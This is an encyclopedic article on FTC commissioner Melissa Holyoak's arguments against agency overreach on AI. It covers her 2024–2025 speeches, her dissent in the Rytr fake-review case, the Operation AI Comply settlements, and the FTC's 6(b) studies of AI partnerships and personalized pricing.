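# Melissa Holyoak on artificial intelligence and the limits of the FTC's power

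## Holyoak's career, the FTC's powers and her argument against overreach

Melissa Holyoak is an American lawyer who served as a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from 25 March 2024 to 17 November 2025. She is now US Attorney for Utah, the chief federal prosecutor in that state. During her term at the FTC, the commissioners debated how far consumer protection law, much of it decades old, applies to companies that make and sell artificial intelligence. Holyoak argued that the agency should pursue fraud, whether the fraudster uses AI or merely advertises it, and study the industry closely, but leave new rules for AI to Congress.

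### Career

Overreach by regulators was her subject before she became a regulator. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), a public-interest law firm in Washington that she led as president and general counsel, describes her clients from those years as class members challenging unfair settlements and "consumers fighting regulatory overreach". From September 2020 to March 2024 she was Solicitor General of Utah, where she oversaw appeals, constitutional defense, antitrust and data privacy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Utah, in *Melissa Holyoak Sworn in as United States Attorney* (2026). (The same press release puts her arrival at the FTC in March 2025. The year is a slip: she was already giving speeches as a commissioner in 2024.)

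Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, appointed Holyoak interim US Attorney for Utah on 17 November 2025, and Holyoak resigned from the FTC the same day (Broadband Breakfast, *Former FTC Commissioner Confirmed as U.S. Attorney in Utah*, 2026). President Trump nominated her for the full post in January 2026. The Senate confirmed her on 18 May by 46 votes to 43 (U.S. Senate, 2026), but the same vote covered 49 nominees, so the narrow margin is a poor guide to what senators thought of her. She took the oath on 28 May.

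### How the FTC works

Five commissioners run the agency. By law, no more than three may come from the same party, as Godoy (2026) notes in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*. Usually three come from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. When Holyoak arrived, Democrats Lina Khan (the chair), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya held the majority, and she and Andrew Ferguson were the Republican minority. In January 2025 Trump made Ferguson chairman, which gave him control of the agenda.

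The commissioners vote on whether to sue, settle, issue a rule or open a study. A commissioner who votes against a decision can publish a dissent, and one who supports it for different reasons can publish a concurrence. These statements are not binding, but a minority commissioner uses them to put her legal reasoning on the record.

In March 2025 Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as Mayer Brown explains in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, holding that the restriction was unconstitutional. Presidents can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service analyzes the decision in *Trump v.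 Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Godoy reported that the nominee the Senate was considering in December 2026 would be the third Republican on the commission.

The Court reasoned in part that the FTC wields executive power. It issues binding regulations, decides cases in in-house proceedings and sues companies in federal court. The broadest law it enforces is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition. Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms, with no list of products or technologies, and most disputes about the FTC and AI are about what those terms cover.

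Deception is the simpler half of the FTC's consumer protection authority. A company deceives if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

Unfairness is harder to prove. Under the unfairness test, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
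- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI*, Holyoak (2024) cited with approval several Section 5 cases, including the FTC's complaint against Ring, a maker of home cameras. The agency alleged that poor security let outsiders take over cameras in children's bedrooms and use them to harass and threaten the children. The injury is plain, a parent buying a camera cannot inspect the manufacturer's security, and it is hard to name a benefit to customers from weak security. The third condition is harder to apply to a new AI product, because the regulator has to put some value on benefits that have barely begun to appear. In her April 2025 keynote, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy*, Holyoak (2025) insisted that the agency rest its unfairness cases on "sound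 economic theories of harm and reliable empirical research".

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a trial and usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Settling is often cheaper for a small firm than fighting. It also lets the agency resolve a case based on a new legal theory that no judge has tested, and other companies will read the settlement as a warning. This is one reason arguments about overreach at the FTC so often take place between commissioners rather than in court.

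The agency can also investigate without accusing anyone. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act it can order companies to answer questions about their business, and its staff can publish what they learn. Holyoak wanted the agency to use these 6(b) studies much more for AI.

### The September 2024 speech

Holyoak gave the keynote *A Path Forward* in New York on 17 September 2024 for the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body. She had been a commissioner for about six months. She credited her colleagues with good intentions but accused them of repeatedly exceeding the limits Congress had set, and gave three examples, none of which concerned AI.

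The first was the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies holding personal health records to tell people when their data leaks. The majority had amended it in April 2024 over a dissent by Holyoak that Ferguson joined. She called the aim laudable but argued that the new text conflicted with the statute behind it, and that once the agency departed from the statute, nothing limited the rule's reach. As written, she argued, the rule now applied to gas stations and convenience stores because they sell "health supplies" such as Advil and Band-Aids.

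Her second example concerned civil penalties, which the FTC can seek from a company that had "actual knowledge" that its conduct was unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the agency mailed companies Notices of Penalty Offenses, form letters that summarize past rulings, some of which date from the 1940s. It sent one about money-making claims to more than 1,100 businesses in October 2021 and one about unsupported product claims to almost 700 marketing companies in April 2023. Holyoak objected to settlements in which the letter was the only evidence of knowledge and described conduct unlike the recipient's own. She called this "backdoor rulemaking" because the agency was using the letter as a regulation without following the procedure for making one. She did not object to penalties where the agency could show actual knowledge, and she had voted for settlements in which the penalties were properly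 based on the violation of an actual rule.

The third example was about formal rulemaking. Under Section 18 of the FTC Act, the commission may propose a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice only if it has reason to believe that such practices are "prevalent". On Holyoak's strict reading, the agency must show that the unfair or deceptive form of a practice is common. Showing that many companies engage in the practice is not enough, since they may be doing so lawfully. She described the requirement as "a bulwark against premature regulation". Regulators who act before they understand a market are the most likely to distort incentives and keep new firms out.

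Holyoak then gave three reasons why overreach matters. One is that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so an agency that makes law on its own is taking a power it does not have, even if the resulting rule is a good one.

Holyoak also makes a practical argument. Congress strikes a balance when it writes a statute, and she argues that an agency that departs from that balance is more likely to write a bad rule. Her evidence was the gas stations. One badly drafted definition is limited support for the claim, because Congress also writes statutes with unintended consequences, but the example does show how a legal limit can keep an overeager agency from making a mistake.

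Her last reason was that Congress might refuse the FTC money and new powers if it could not trust the agency to follow the law as written. One power she said the FTC would like is authority to recover money in federal court for first-time violations of Section 5. Congress had punished the agency before. As Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts, the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children in 1978, and the *Washington Post* editorial board mocked it as a would-be "great national nanny". According to an account by the economist J. Howard Beales, which Holyoak quoted, Congress at one point withheld funding and shut the agency for several days, later barred it from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and did not reauthorize it for fourteen years. She saw signs of a repeat in 2024, when the chairman of a House subcommittee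 questioned the FTC's budget request partly because the agency was "exceeding its statutory authority".

In the second part of the speech, Holyoak turned from the agency's authority to the majority's arguments, accusing the majority of attacking straw men. Her main example was the word "surveillance", which the agency had been using for targeted advertising and for personalized pricing (setting prices with data about the individual buyer). She said the label made lawful conduct sound sinister and gave the impression that the agency had decided the question before studying it. She was just as impatient with "data minimization", the principle that a company should collect only the data its service needs. Under that principle, the owner of a free fashion blog could collect more data by redescribing the service as a fashion blog that is free because it shows targeted ads. He could then redescribe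 it again to include selling data to brokers. The principle would end up constraining very little, while lawyers would profit from the work it created.

### What she proposed for AI

Holyoak applied the logic of the prevalence requirement to AI. She said she understood the appeal of "guardrails" and "rules of the road", but that an agency that writes them before it has rigorous evidence will probably reduce innovation and hurt the people it means to protect. She also warned against "salience bias", by which she meant assuming that a few highly visible problems are typical of a larger one. For example, a news story about a cloned voice that tricks a grandmother does not by itself show how common such calls are, or whether existing law can deal with them.

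Her argument was about who should make the rules. She said that if Congress gave the FTC authority to carry out defined AI rules, "I would vigorously enforce that law. But the Commission is not Congress." In the meantime, she proposed a four-part program.

Holyoak thinks the FTC's first priority should be to stop fraud that AI makes more effective. Her example of good work was the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest that offered a prize for ways to counter voice-cloning scams. Some winners used AI algorithms to tell real voices from synthetic ones. She liked the contest partly because it did not restrict voice cloning, which also restores speech to people who have lost it through illness or accident.

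Holyoak also argued that the agency should stop false claims about what AI products can do or earn. She had voted that summer for an amended complaint against FBA Machine, whose operators allegedly promised large incomes from AI-powered online stores and left their customers in debt. Such cases also help honest companies, which compete with those making false claims.

The third part was to learn how companies develop and use AI, through 6(b) studies, workshops or enforcement. The last was to treat AI as one market-wide issue and consider consumer protection and competition together. If dominant firms were becoming more dominant by gathering AI tools and the data needed to build them, she wanted the agency to look at that carefully.

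Holyoak still saw an active role for the FTC. She said in the speech that staying within the law did not require "a crabbed view of harm", and that the agency could and should address identity theft, intrusion into the home, the undermining of parents' choices, and banks and online platforms dropping customers for their political or religious beliefs. The last of these is much less settled as consumer protection law than identity theft. She was most restrained where she thought the FTC was making policy for a new technology, and less so where she thought the harm was obvious. Her critics could fairly reply that salience bias is most likely to affect judgments about harms that seem obvious.

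### From dissent to policy

Eight days after the speech, the majority announced a settlement with Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could draft product reviews. Holyoak dissented, and the case became her standard example of overreach by the agency. She returned to it on 30 January 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman, in *A New Season at the FTC* (Holyoak, 2025), a speech to competition lawyers in Miami. She said the agency must be "circumspect when policing AI" and should concentrate on fraud and on understanding the industry, without seeking "to stretch our statutory authorities". She argued that the Khan majority had punished the developer of a neutral tool, and that the lesson for entrepreneurs was not to invest in innovation.

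Her program was recognizably the one from September, but her reasons had shifted. In 2024 she had argued mostly from the separation of powers and from lack of evidence. Now she put national interest near the front, arguing that the United States had an economic and security stake in being first in AI and that clumsy enforcement could make it lose the lead. She cited events from a few days earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model apparently comparable to ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost, and large technology companies had lost nearly a trillion dollars in market value, including more than $593 billion at Nvidia. She took this to show how quickly ideas about the leading firms could change, and thought it raised the question of what barriers to entry there really are. The question is reasonable, but a week of share prices is the kind of very salient evidence she had warned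 regulators about a few months earlier.

In April 2025, a month after Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Holyoak gave a keynote to a conference of privacy professionals in Washington. She said the FTC should "apply—but must avoid stretching" its authority under Section 5. She promised a predictable environment for AI developers and aggressive action against AI-powered scams, and said that under Ferguson the commission would promote AI growth and not hamper it "with misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation". She also discussed the states, where legislators had introduced more than 500 AI-related bills. The FTC and the Justice Department had asked the public to identify state and federal regulations that harm competition, and she urged her listeners to respond.

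In both 2025 speeches, Holyoak gave the usual disclaimer that she spoke only for herself, but she was now describing what the commission would do rather than what it ought to stop doing, as she had in 2024. Neither speech included her earlier pledge to enforce AI rules if Congress passed them.

### The case on the other side

Khan argued that existing law already covered AI and that the agency's job was to apply it, so she did not accept that she was making new law. "Although these tools are novel, they are not exempt from existing rules," she wrote in a May 2023 *New York Times* essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*. When she announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, including Rytr, she repeated her motto that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

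The essay also argued against waiting to act. In the mid-2000s, Khan wrote, officials let the big internet platforms grow with little interference. She argued that the concentration of power and loss of privacy that followed were the result of policy choices and were not inevitable. A regulator who waits for complete evidence may find that the market has already settled and the harm is hard to undo. She therefore concluded that the FTC would look beyond the small-time scammers who use AI tools to the upstream firms that supply them.

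Holyoak and Khan agreed on much of this. Holyoak never asked for an AI exemption. She voted for several of the September 2024 cases, and Khan joined Holyoak's concurrence in one of them, against DoNotPay, a company that sold an "AI lawyer". Their real disagreement was over whether Section 5, which applies to AI, reaches a toolmaker that has deceived nobody. Khan's motto is a good one, but it doesn't settle that question. Her essay gives no test for separating an upstream firm that enables fraud from one whose product somebody might misuse. It also contains little about the harm that mistaken enforcement can do, which was Holyoak's greatest worry.

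Holyoak's argument also has gaps. She asked for more evidence before the agency acts but did not say how much would be enough. The prevalence requirement applies to making rules; the FTC can sue over a practice that only one company engages in. When she extended the same caution to AI policy in general, she never said what study findings would justify going further, or who should bear the losses while the study is under way. If Congress does not act, her principle of leaving the matter to Congress leaves some harms without a remedy. She would have had to say that this was acceptable, as she may well have believed.

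After Holyoak left the agency, others made a similar argument about overreach against a commission with no Democrats. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency would use Section 5 against companies that allegedly distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. Trump had ordered the statement and wanted it to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. In a joint comment, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing in part that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the agency itself acknowledged that the FTC Act contains no express provision for overriding state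 law.

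## Enforcement: the Rytr dissent and cases about false AI claims

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, five cases against companies that sold AI tools or used AI as a selling point. The commissioners voted unanimously for four of the cases and three to two for the fifth, against Rytr, with Holyoak and Ferguson dissenting. Khan's majority believed that Rytr had sold a tool for writing fake reviews. Holyoak saw the product as a drafting aid and thought the majority was punishing Rytr for what its customers might have done with it.

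### The product and the charges

Rytr sold a writing assistant built on generative AI. A subscriber picked one of 43 "use cases", such as an email, a blog post or a story plot, filled in a short form and received a draft to use elsewhere. Free accounts had a monthly limit, and $29 a month bought unlimited text for all 43 use cases. The company earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, according to the FTC's *Complaint*.

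One of the uses, available from April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language, a tone ("funny", "critical", "convincing") and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords and could ask for up to three versions. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection and got a testimonial from a professional roofer who had supposedly used the company for two years. The users had supplied none of these details. The FTC alleged that such a review would "almost certainly be false" for whoever posted it.

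The agency also had figures from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000, and 630 over 100. In December 2022 one subscriber produced more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Someone who had signed up with a business email address produced thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

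The majority charged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive and that offering the service was an unfair practice. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it paid nothing but was barred for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" customer reviews or testimonials. Rytr had already withdrawn its review feature and could keep selling its other 42 features. After a period of public comment, the FTC made the order final in December 2024, again by three votes to two.

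### Injury and benefits

The majority inferred substantial injury, the first condition of the unfairness test, from the product's design. It reasoned that because Rytr's tool could generate unlimited convincing reviews from almost no input, its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fakes. Shoppers who believed the fakes would waste money, and honest competitors would lose sales. Shoppers could not protect themselves because they could not tell a generated review from a real one.

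Holyoak disputed the start of this chain, not its last step. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she pointed out that the FTC had not alleged that anyone ever posted a draft. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," she wrote. The majority had assumed that users copied the drafts without reading or correcting them. If Rytr expected that, she asked, why did it offer up to three versions to compare? She also noted that the agency gave no time period for most of its figures, so a subscriber with a hundred drafts might have accumulated them over years.

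Holyoak's main complaint was that the majority found no benefits in the tool. She argued that when a tool saves people work, that is generally "a feature, not a bug". Some customers might post honest reviews they would not otherwise have written, which would inform shoppers and help good businesses. She thought even the invented details could be useful. A dog owner who read the draft about reduced shedding might remember that the pet had in fact been shedding more, correct the draft and publish a more informative review. She also thought customers benefited from a plan that let them use the whole suite without a character limit.

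The argument about saving effort is stronger for a tool that tidies up what a customer wants to say than for Rytr, which saved customers much of the effort of deciding what to say. Holyoak also gave no example of a person who had used the tool as she imagined, so the benefits she described were about as hypothetical as the majority's injuries. But the FTC brought the charge, so it had to show that the benefits did not outweigh the harm.

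### What the volume of drafts proves

Consumer advocates thought Holyoak was asking for too much. Consumer Reports (2024), the nonprofit product tester, argued in a comment supporting the settlement that the FTC did not need to find a posted review, because the statute covers a practice that is "likely to cause" injury. It argued that the typical review from this tool would mislead anyone who read it.

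For the heaviest users that inference seems right. The subscriber with the replica handbags generated more than 1,200 reviews a day, which is more than anyone could honestly write. Holyoak came close to conceding the point in a footnote, where she accepted that several of the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used". The remaining dispute over these users is whether they used the reviews, and it is hard to see why anyone would generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies without meaning to post them. Still, the FTC had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched review sites for them. It could not point to one match, which is a real gap in its case even if the law did not require a match.

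Volume is much weaker evidence that the tool had no legitimate use. The FTC did not state how many people had used the review feature, so the 630 subscribers with over 100 drafts could have been most of its users or a small fraction. Rytr advertised that more than eight million writers trusted its service as a whole, according to Truth in Advertising (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive marketing. An allegation of "no or de minimis" legitimate use needs a total number of users to support it.

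The advocates filled part of this gap with arguments about the tool's design. Consumer Reports observed that an honest reviewer would have to delete most of what the tool had invented and add the real experience, which leaves little reason to start with the draft. Rytr's website had promised reviews in four easy steps, which did not include editing. Truth in Advertising added that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr marketed itself to companies and marketers. The marketing is good evidence, but the economic argument is weaker because the review tool came with every subscription and with free accounts, so nobody had to buy it separately.

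Consumer Reports also had a precedent in the case against Qchex, a company that let customers create checks on any bank account number without checking that they controlled the account. The FTC sued Qchex for an unfair practice and won, although its customers committed the fraud. The case weighs heavily against the view that a toolmaker can never be liable for what its customers do. It matches Rytr less closely, because fraudsters had already used the checks by the time the FTC sued.

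Holyoak also objected to the remedy. She argued that even if Rytr had broken the law, a complete ban on offering a review service went too far, because the FTC had alleged that customers might misuse the service and had not shown that the service itself was harmful. The evidence favors her on this point. The worst facts in the complaint were about the number of reviews, and Consumer Reports itself thought that Rytr should have capped reviews per user and monitored for abuse. The majority could have ordered those measures instead. But the ban covered only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them, so Rytr could still sell a general writing tool that a customer might use for a review.

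Consumer Reports was disappointed that neither dissent dealt with the damage fake reviews do. That is a little unfair to Holyoak, who agreed that honest businesses lose sales to competitors who post them. Smith (2024) notes in *The Growing AI Conundrum* that a month before Rytr she had also joined a unanimous vote for a rule that bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. She wanted the agency to pursue the people who post fake reviews.

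### Means and instrumentalities

The majority's other charge, which did not involve weighing benefits, relied on the means-and-instrumentalities theory. Under that theory, a firm that never deals with consumers can break Section 5 by giving others the tools to deceive them. Holyoak objected that this kind of liability depends on a misrepresentation by the defendant, and that Rytr had made no false statement to anyone. Rytr's users chose the tone, whether a review would be favorable, and whether to edit or post it, so in her view they were responsible if they praised a product they had never tried.

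Her description leaves out what Rytr's software contributed. The dog owner may have picked the tone, but the software came up with the detail about a shinier coat. Holyoak spent only a few lines on the fairly new question of who is responsible for a sentence invented by a program, the company that runs it or the customer who publishes the sentence. Her answer is defensible, since a draft deceives nobody until someone publishes it.

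The fuller legal argument is in Ferguson's dissent, which Holyoak joined. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) traced the theory to *Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer had not fooled its own customers, but the Court held it responsible for giving the shops a means of defrauding the public. According to Ferguson, the agency had traditionally used the theory in two kinds of case. In the first, defendants supplied goods that were deceptive in themselves or had no purpose except to break the law, such as the punchboards that shops used for illegal lotteries. In the second, they wrote misleading sales material for someone else to repeat.

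He argued that Rytr's tool had both lawful and unlawful uses, and that the maker of such a product should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. Otherwise, he said, the theory would also cover the makers of pencils, printers and Microsoft Word. He cited the FTC's own rule against impersonating businesses and government. Earlier in 2024 the agency had dropped a means-and-instrumentalities provision from that rule after commenters objected that it would make suppliers liable even if they knew nothing of the fraud. The agency then proposed a new version with a knowledge requirement.

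Ferguson also raised the First Amendment, because Rytr's product helps people write, and he argued that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. But he conceded that he might have agreed with the decision to file the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. On that view, the case depended largely on a claim that the majority had asserted but not shown to be true.

The comparison with pencils is too simple, though, because a pencil does not make up a satisfied customer. ChatGPT is a closer comparison. When Consumer Reports asked it for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, it wrote them. Consumer Reports still thought ChatGPT and Rytr should fare differently under the unfairness test. A general-purpose chatbot has many benefits, and guarding against every misuse would be expensive and might block some good uses, whereas Rytr's review feature did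 one thing. This distinction is workable, and it answers the fear that the Rytr theory would make every AI developer liable. The ChatGPT result also suggests that the ban would not have stopped many fake reviews, since a determined cheat could use a chatbot instead.

Consumer Reports accused Ferguson of requiring actual knowledge when "reason to know" is enough. He had stated both standards, although in his conclusion he wrote only that the government must show the defendant "knew". The looser standard is worse for Rytr, whose records contained thousands of reviews for one business, generated by a subscriber whose email address matched that business. But as Holyoak noted, the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew what happened to the drafts.

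The two dissents are not fully consistent. Holyoak emphasized that the defendant must have made a misrepresentation, unless the product is inherently unfair or deceptive. Ferguson would also hold liable a company that made no misrepresentation but knowingly supplied a neutral product to a fraudster. Holyoak wrote that she shared his views on the charge, so she may have seen no conflict. The difference could decide a case against an AI developer that discovers a customer's fraud and keeps the account open.

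### The reversal

The final order lasted a year. On 22 December 2025, five weeks after Holyoak left the agency, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only remaining commissioners, set it aside with Rytr's consent. The Trump administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan that July to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The two commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that the order therefore protected nobody and that any burden it placed on innovation was undue. They gave no example of a product that Rytr or anyone else had held back because of it.

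They adopted Ferguson's version of the law on means and instrumentalities, under which a seller is liable if it knows or has reason to know of the fraud. The developer of a neutral tool is therefore not immune under the new reasoning, but they decided that Rytr's usage figures did not show such knowledge. On unfairness, they followed Holyoak's argument closely without citing her, finding that the FTC had not adequately alleged likely injury and that fast drafting had real benefits. They quoted Ferguson several times. They cited a footnote of Holyoak's for the point that the FTC had not alleged that any draft was published, but did not mention that she accepted in the same footnote that some of the reviews were probably fake if used.

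Their reading of the complaint is also generous to Rytr. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, "including creating an editable first draft of a review". The paragraph they cited contains a single sentence, in which the 2024 majority accused the service of generating "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort".

Lawyers at Hogan Lovells called the FTC's decision to vacate the Rytr order unusual. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports their observation that in 25 years the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify an order. The article also notes that state regulators may bring cases where the FTC has lost interest. The FTC continued to act against fake reviews. At about the same time, it sent companies warning letters about its 2024 rule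 on such reviews, with possible penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The law firm Fox Rothschild saw this as a shift in focus from the technology to the people who publish fake reviews, which Holyoak had wanted.

Holyoak objected to the original settlement partly because she thought the agency should not use settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject. The FTC has since reversed its position on the same complaint, and no court has ruled on either position.

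### The cases she supported

On the day she dissented in Rytr, Holyoak voted for a settlement with DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. It had allegedly never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it employed no attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits and stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence.

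Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that people will benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim about it. She added that the DoNotPay settlement was no reason to prefer expensive professionals, and she hoped that AI would make many services cheaper. In a footnote she pointed to Utah's program for testing new kinds of legal service. Khan joined her statement. Ferguson (2024), in a separate *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that DoNotPay had credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece.

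The other three cases in the sweep were about promises of easy money from online stores. FBA Machine, which Holyoak had cited in her speech the week before, cost consumers more than $15.9 million, according to the FTC. Ascend Ecom allegedly took at least $25 million with a similar offer. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training and as much as $35,000 for a ready-made store. All five commissioners voted for all three complaints. Arnold & Porter wrote in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) that the four cases other than Rytr would have been unremarkable without the AI connection.

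Holyoak distinguishes these cases from Rytr by who made the false claim. DoNotPay and the store schemes allegedly deceived the people who paid them. Rytr's subscribers got the drafts they paid for, and the people at risk were strangers who might later read the reviews. She would hold a seller responsible for its own claims about AI, however novel the product, but not for a customer's misuse of a neutral tool. An advantage of this rule is that a company can check its own advertising much more easily than it can check its customers. The rule works least well for an honest seller whose product mostly attracts cheats, because the outcome then depends entirely on whether the product counts as neutral.

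Her later votes fit the same pattern. In December 2024 she joined a unanimous vote against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. In January 2025, according to the FTC, the commissioners voted unanimously for a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had claimed that its automated tool could make any website comply with disability-access standards. Holyoak joined Ferguson's (2025) *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which supported the deception charge. He took no position on whether disability law makes a website responsible for outside pages that it relies on, a question Congress had given to other agencies.

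In November 2024, Holyoak supported the FTC's deception complaint against Evolv but thought part of the settlement exceeded the agency's powers. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners that were used in more than 800 schools, and the FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed they would detect all weapons. In 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Holyoak opposed the settlement's requirement that Evolv tell certain schools they could cancel their multi-year contracts.

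The agency had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction in federal court. The Supreme Court had unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this section does not let the agency recover money. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that excusing schools from future payments was in effect a refund, and that it rewrote contracts that contained no right to cancel. Congress had authorized such remedies in a different section, for different violations.

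Ferguson found her view "sensible" but disagreed. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority" but still within it, because the order only stopped Evolv from collecting money in the future. He added that the victim of a material misrepresentation can already cancel a contract under ordinary contract law. If so, the notice was closer to telling schools about an existing right than to creating a new one. On Holyoak's reading, a school that no longer trusted its scanners would have had to keep paying or challenge Evolv on its own.

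## Studies of AI markets, pricing and competition

Holyoak wanted the FTC to learn about AI markets before acting on them, mainly through 6(b) studies, in which the agency questions companies without accusing them of breaking the law. On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, the FTC published results from two such studies. Holyoak voted to release a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, but voted against releasing early findings on personalized pricing. She cared a good deal about what studies were called, and wanted the agency to finish them before publishing and to leave out predictions.

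Ferguson explained the purpose of such studies more fully than Holyoak did. When the FTC opened the pricing study in July 2024, he wrote that the agency's job was to report the facts to Congress and the public, whether or not it found anything illegal. An earlier FTC report on meatpacking, for example, had led to the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921. Holyoak also expected the results to help Congress, which was considering privacy legislation, but she thought they might help the agency bring cases too.

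### The AI partnerships report

In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to five companies about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, according to an FTC staff blog post, and were also building their own AI models.

According to the FTC's summary of the deals, the investors received significant equity and a share of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, exercise control or demand exclusivity. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so much of the money would return to the investor as revenue. In exchange, the developers got large amounts of computing power at a discount. The partners also shared technical and business information. One cloud company described what it learned as a "multi-year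 crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report. Holyoak acknowledged that some of it relied on public reporting, but valued its detail about deals that outsiders had known only in outline. She thought it left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were heavily influencing how AI products and markets develop.

She dissented from the report's fifth section, where staff listed "areas to watch". A cloud company might limit the computing power available to its partner or to other developers. A developer might find it too expensive to change cloud providers. An investor might use what it learned about its partner's models to build competing ones.

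Holyoak gave no reasons of her own for rejecting this section, but said she shared Ferguson's concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that staff were speculating. They had completed the study within a year and looked at only three partnerships. He accepted that speed may have been appropriate in a fast-moving industry, but thought such a narrow study could not support broad conclusions about AI, or even about the partnerships themselves. Staff had admitted that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

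He was right that contract terms do not establish effects. A promise to spend billions on one company's cloud may trap a developer, or it may be a fair price for cheap computing power. Staff would have needed evidence from developers outside the partnerships to tell which. Khan did not help her staff's case when she said in the press release that the report showed how such deals "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. She left out most of the qualifications staff had used.

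But the section Holyoak rejected contained some of the study's best evidence. In one internal document, an employee of a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce AI chips. Staff also reported that more than one partnership restricted the developer's dealings with other companies. These were facts about the deals, and staff obtained them with the power Holyoak wanted the agency to use more. She could have asked staff to separate these facts from the predictions instead of rejecting the whole section.

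### Personalized pricing

Holyoak had supported the pricing study from the start. The commissioners voted unanimously in July 2024 to send orders to eight companies, middlemen whose tools help retailers set and target prices. She hoped the answers would reveal more about data brokers and similar businesses, which work out of public view.

In her concurrence, Holyoak objected to the name "surveillance pricing", the kind of label she attacked again in her September speech. Ferguson disliked it too, noting that insurers and lenders have to base prices on personal details because the price must reflect the risk. Holyoak also did not want the new study to delay one on pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in prescription drug coverage. Every commissioner had promised Congress to support that earlier study. Ferguson also wanted it finished, but he thought the majority's rulemaking, not the pricing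 study, was draining the agency's resources. He considered the pricing study urgent because technology "moves faster than government".

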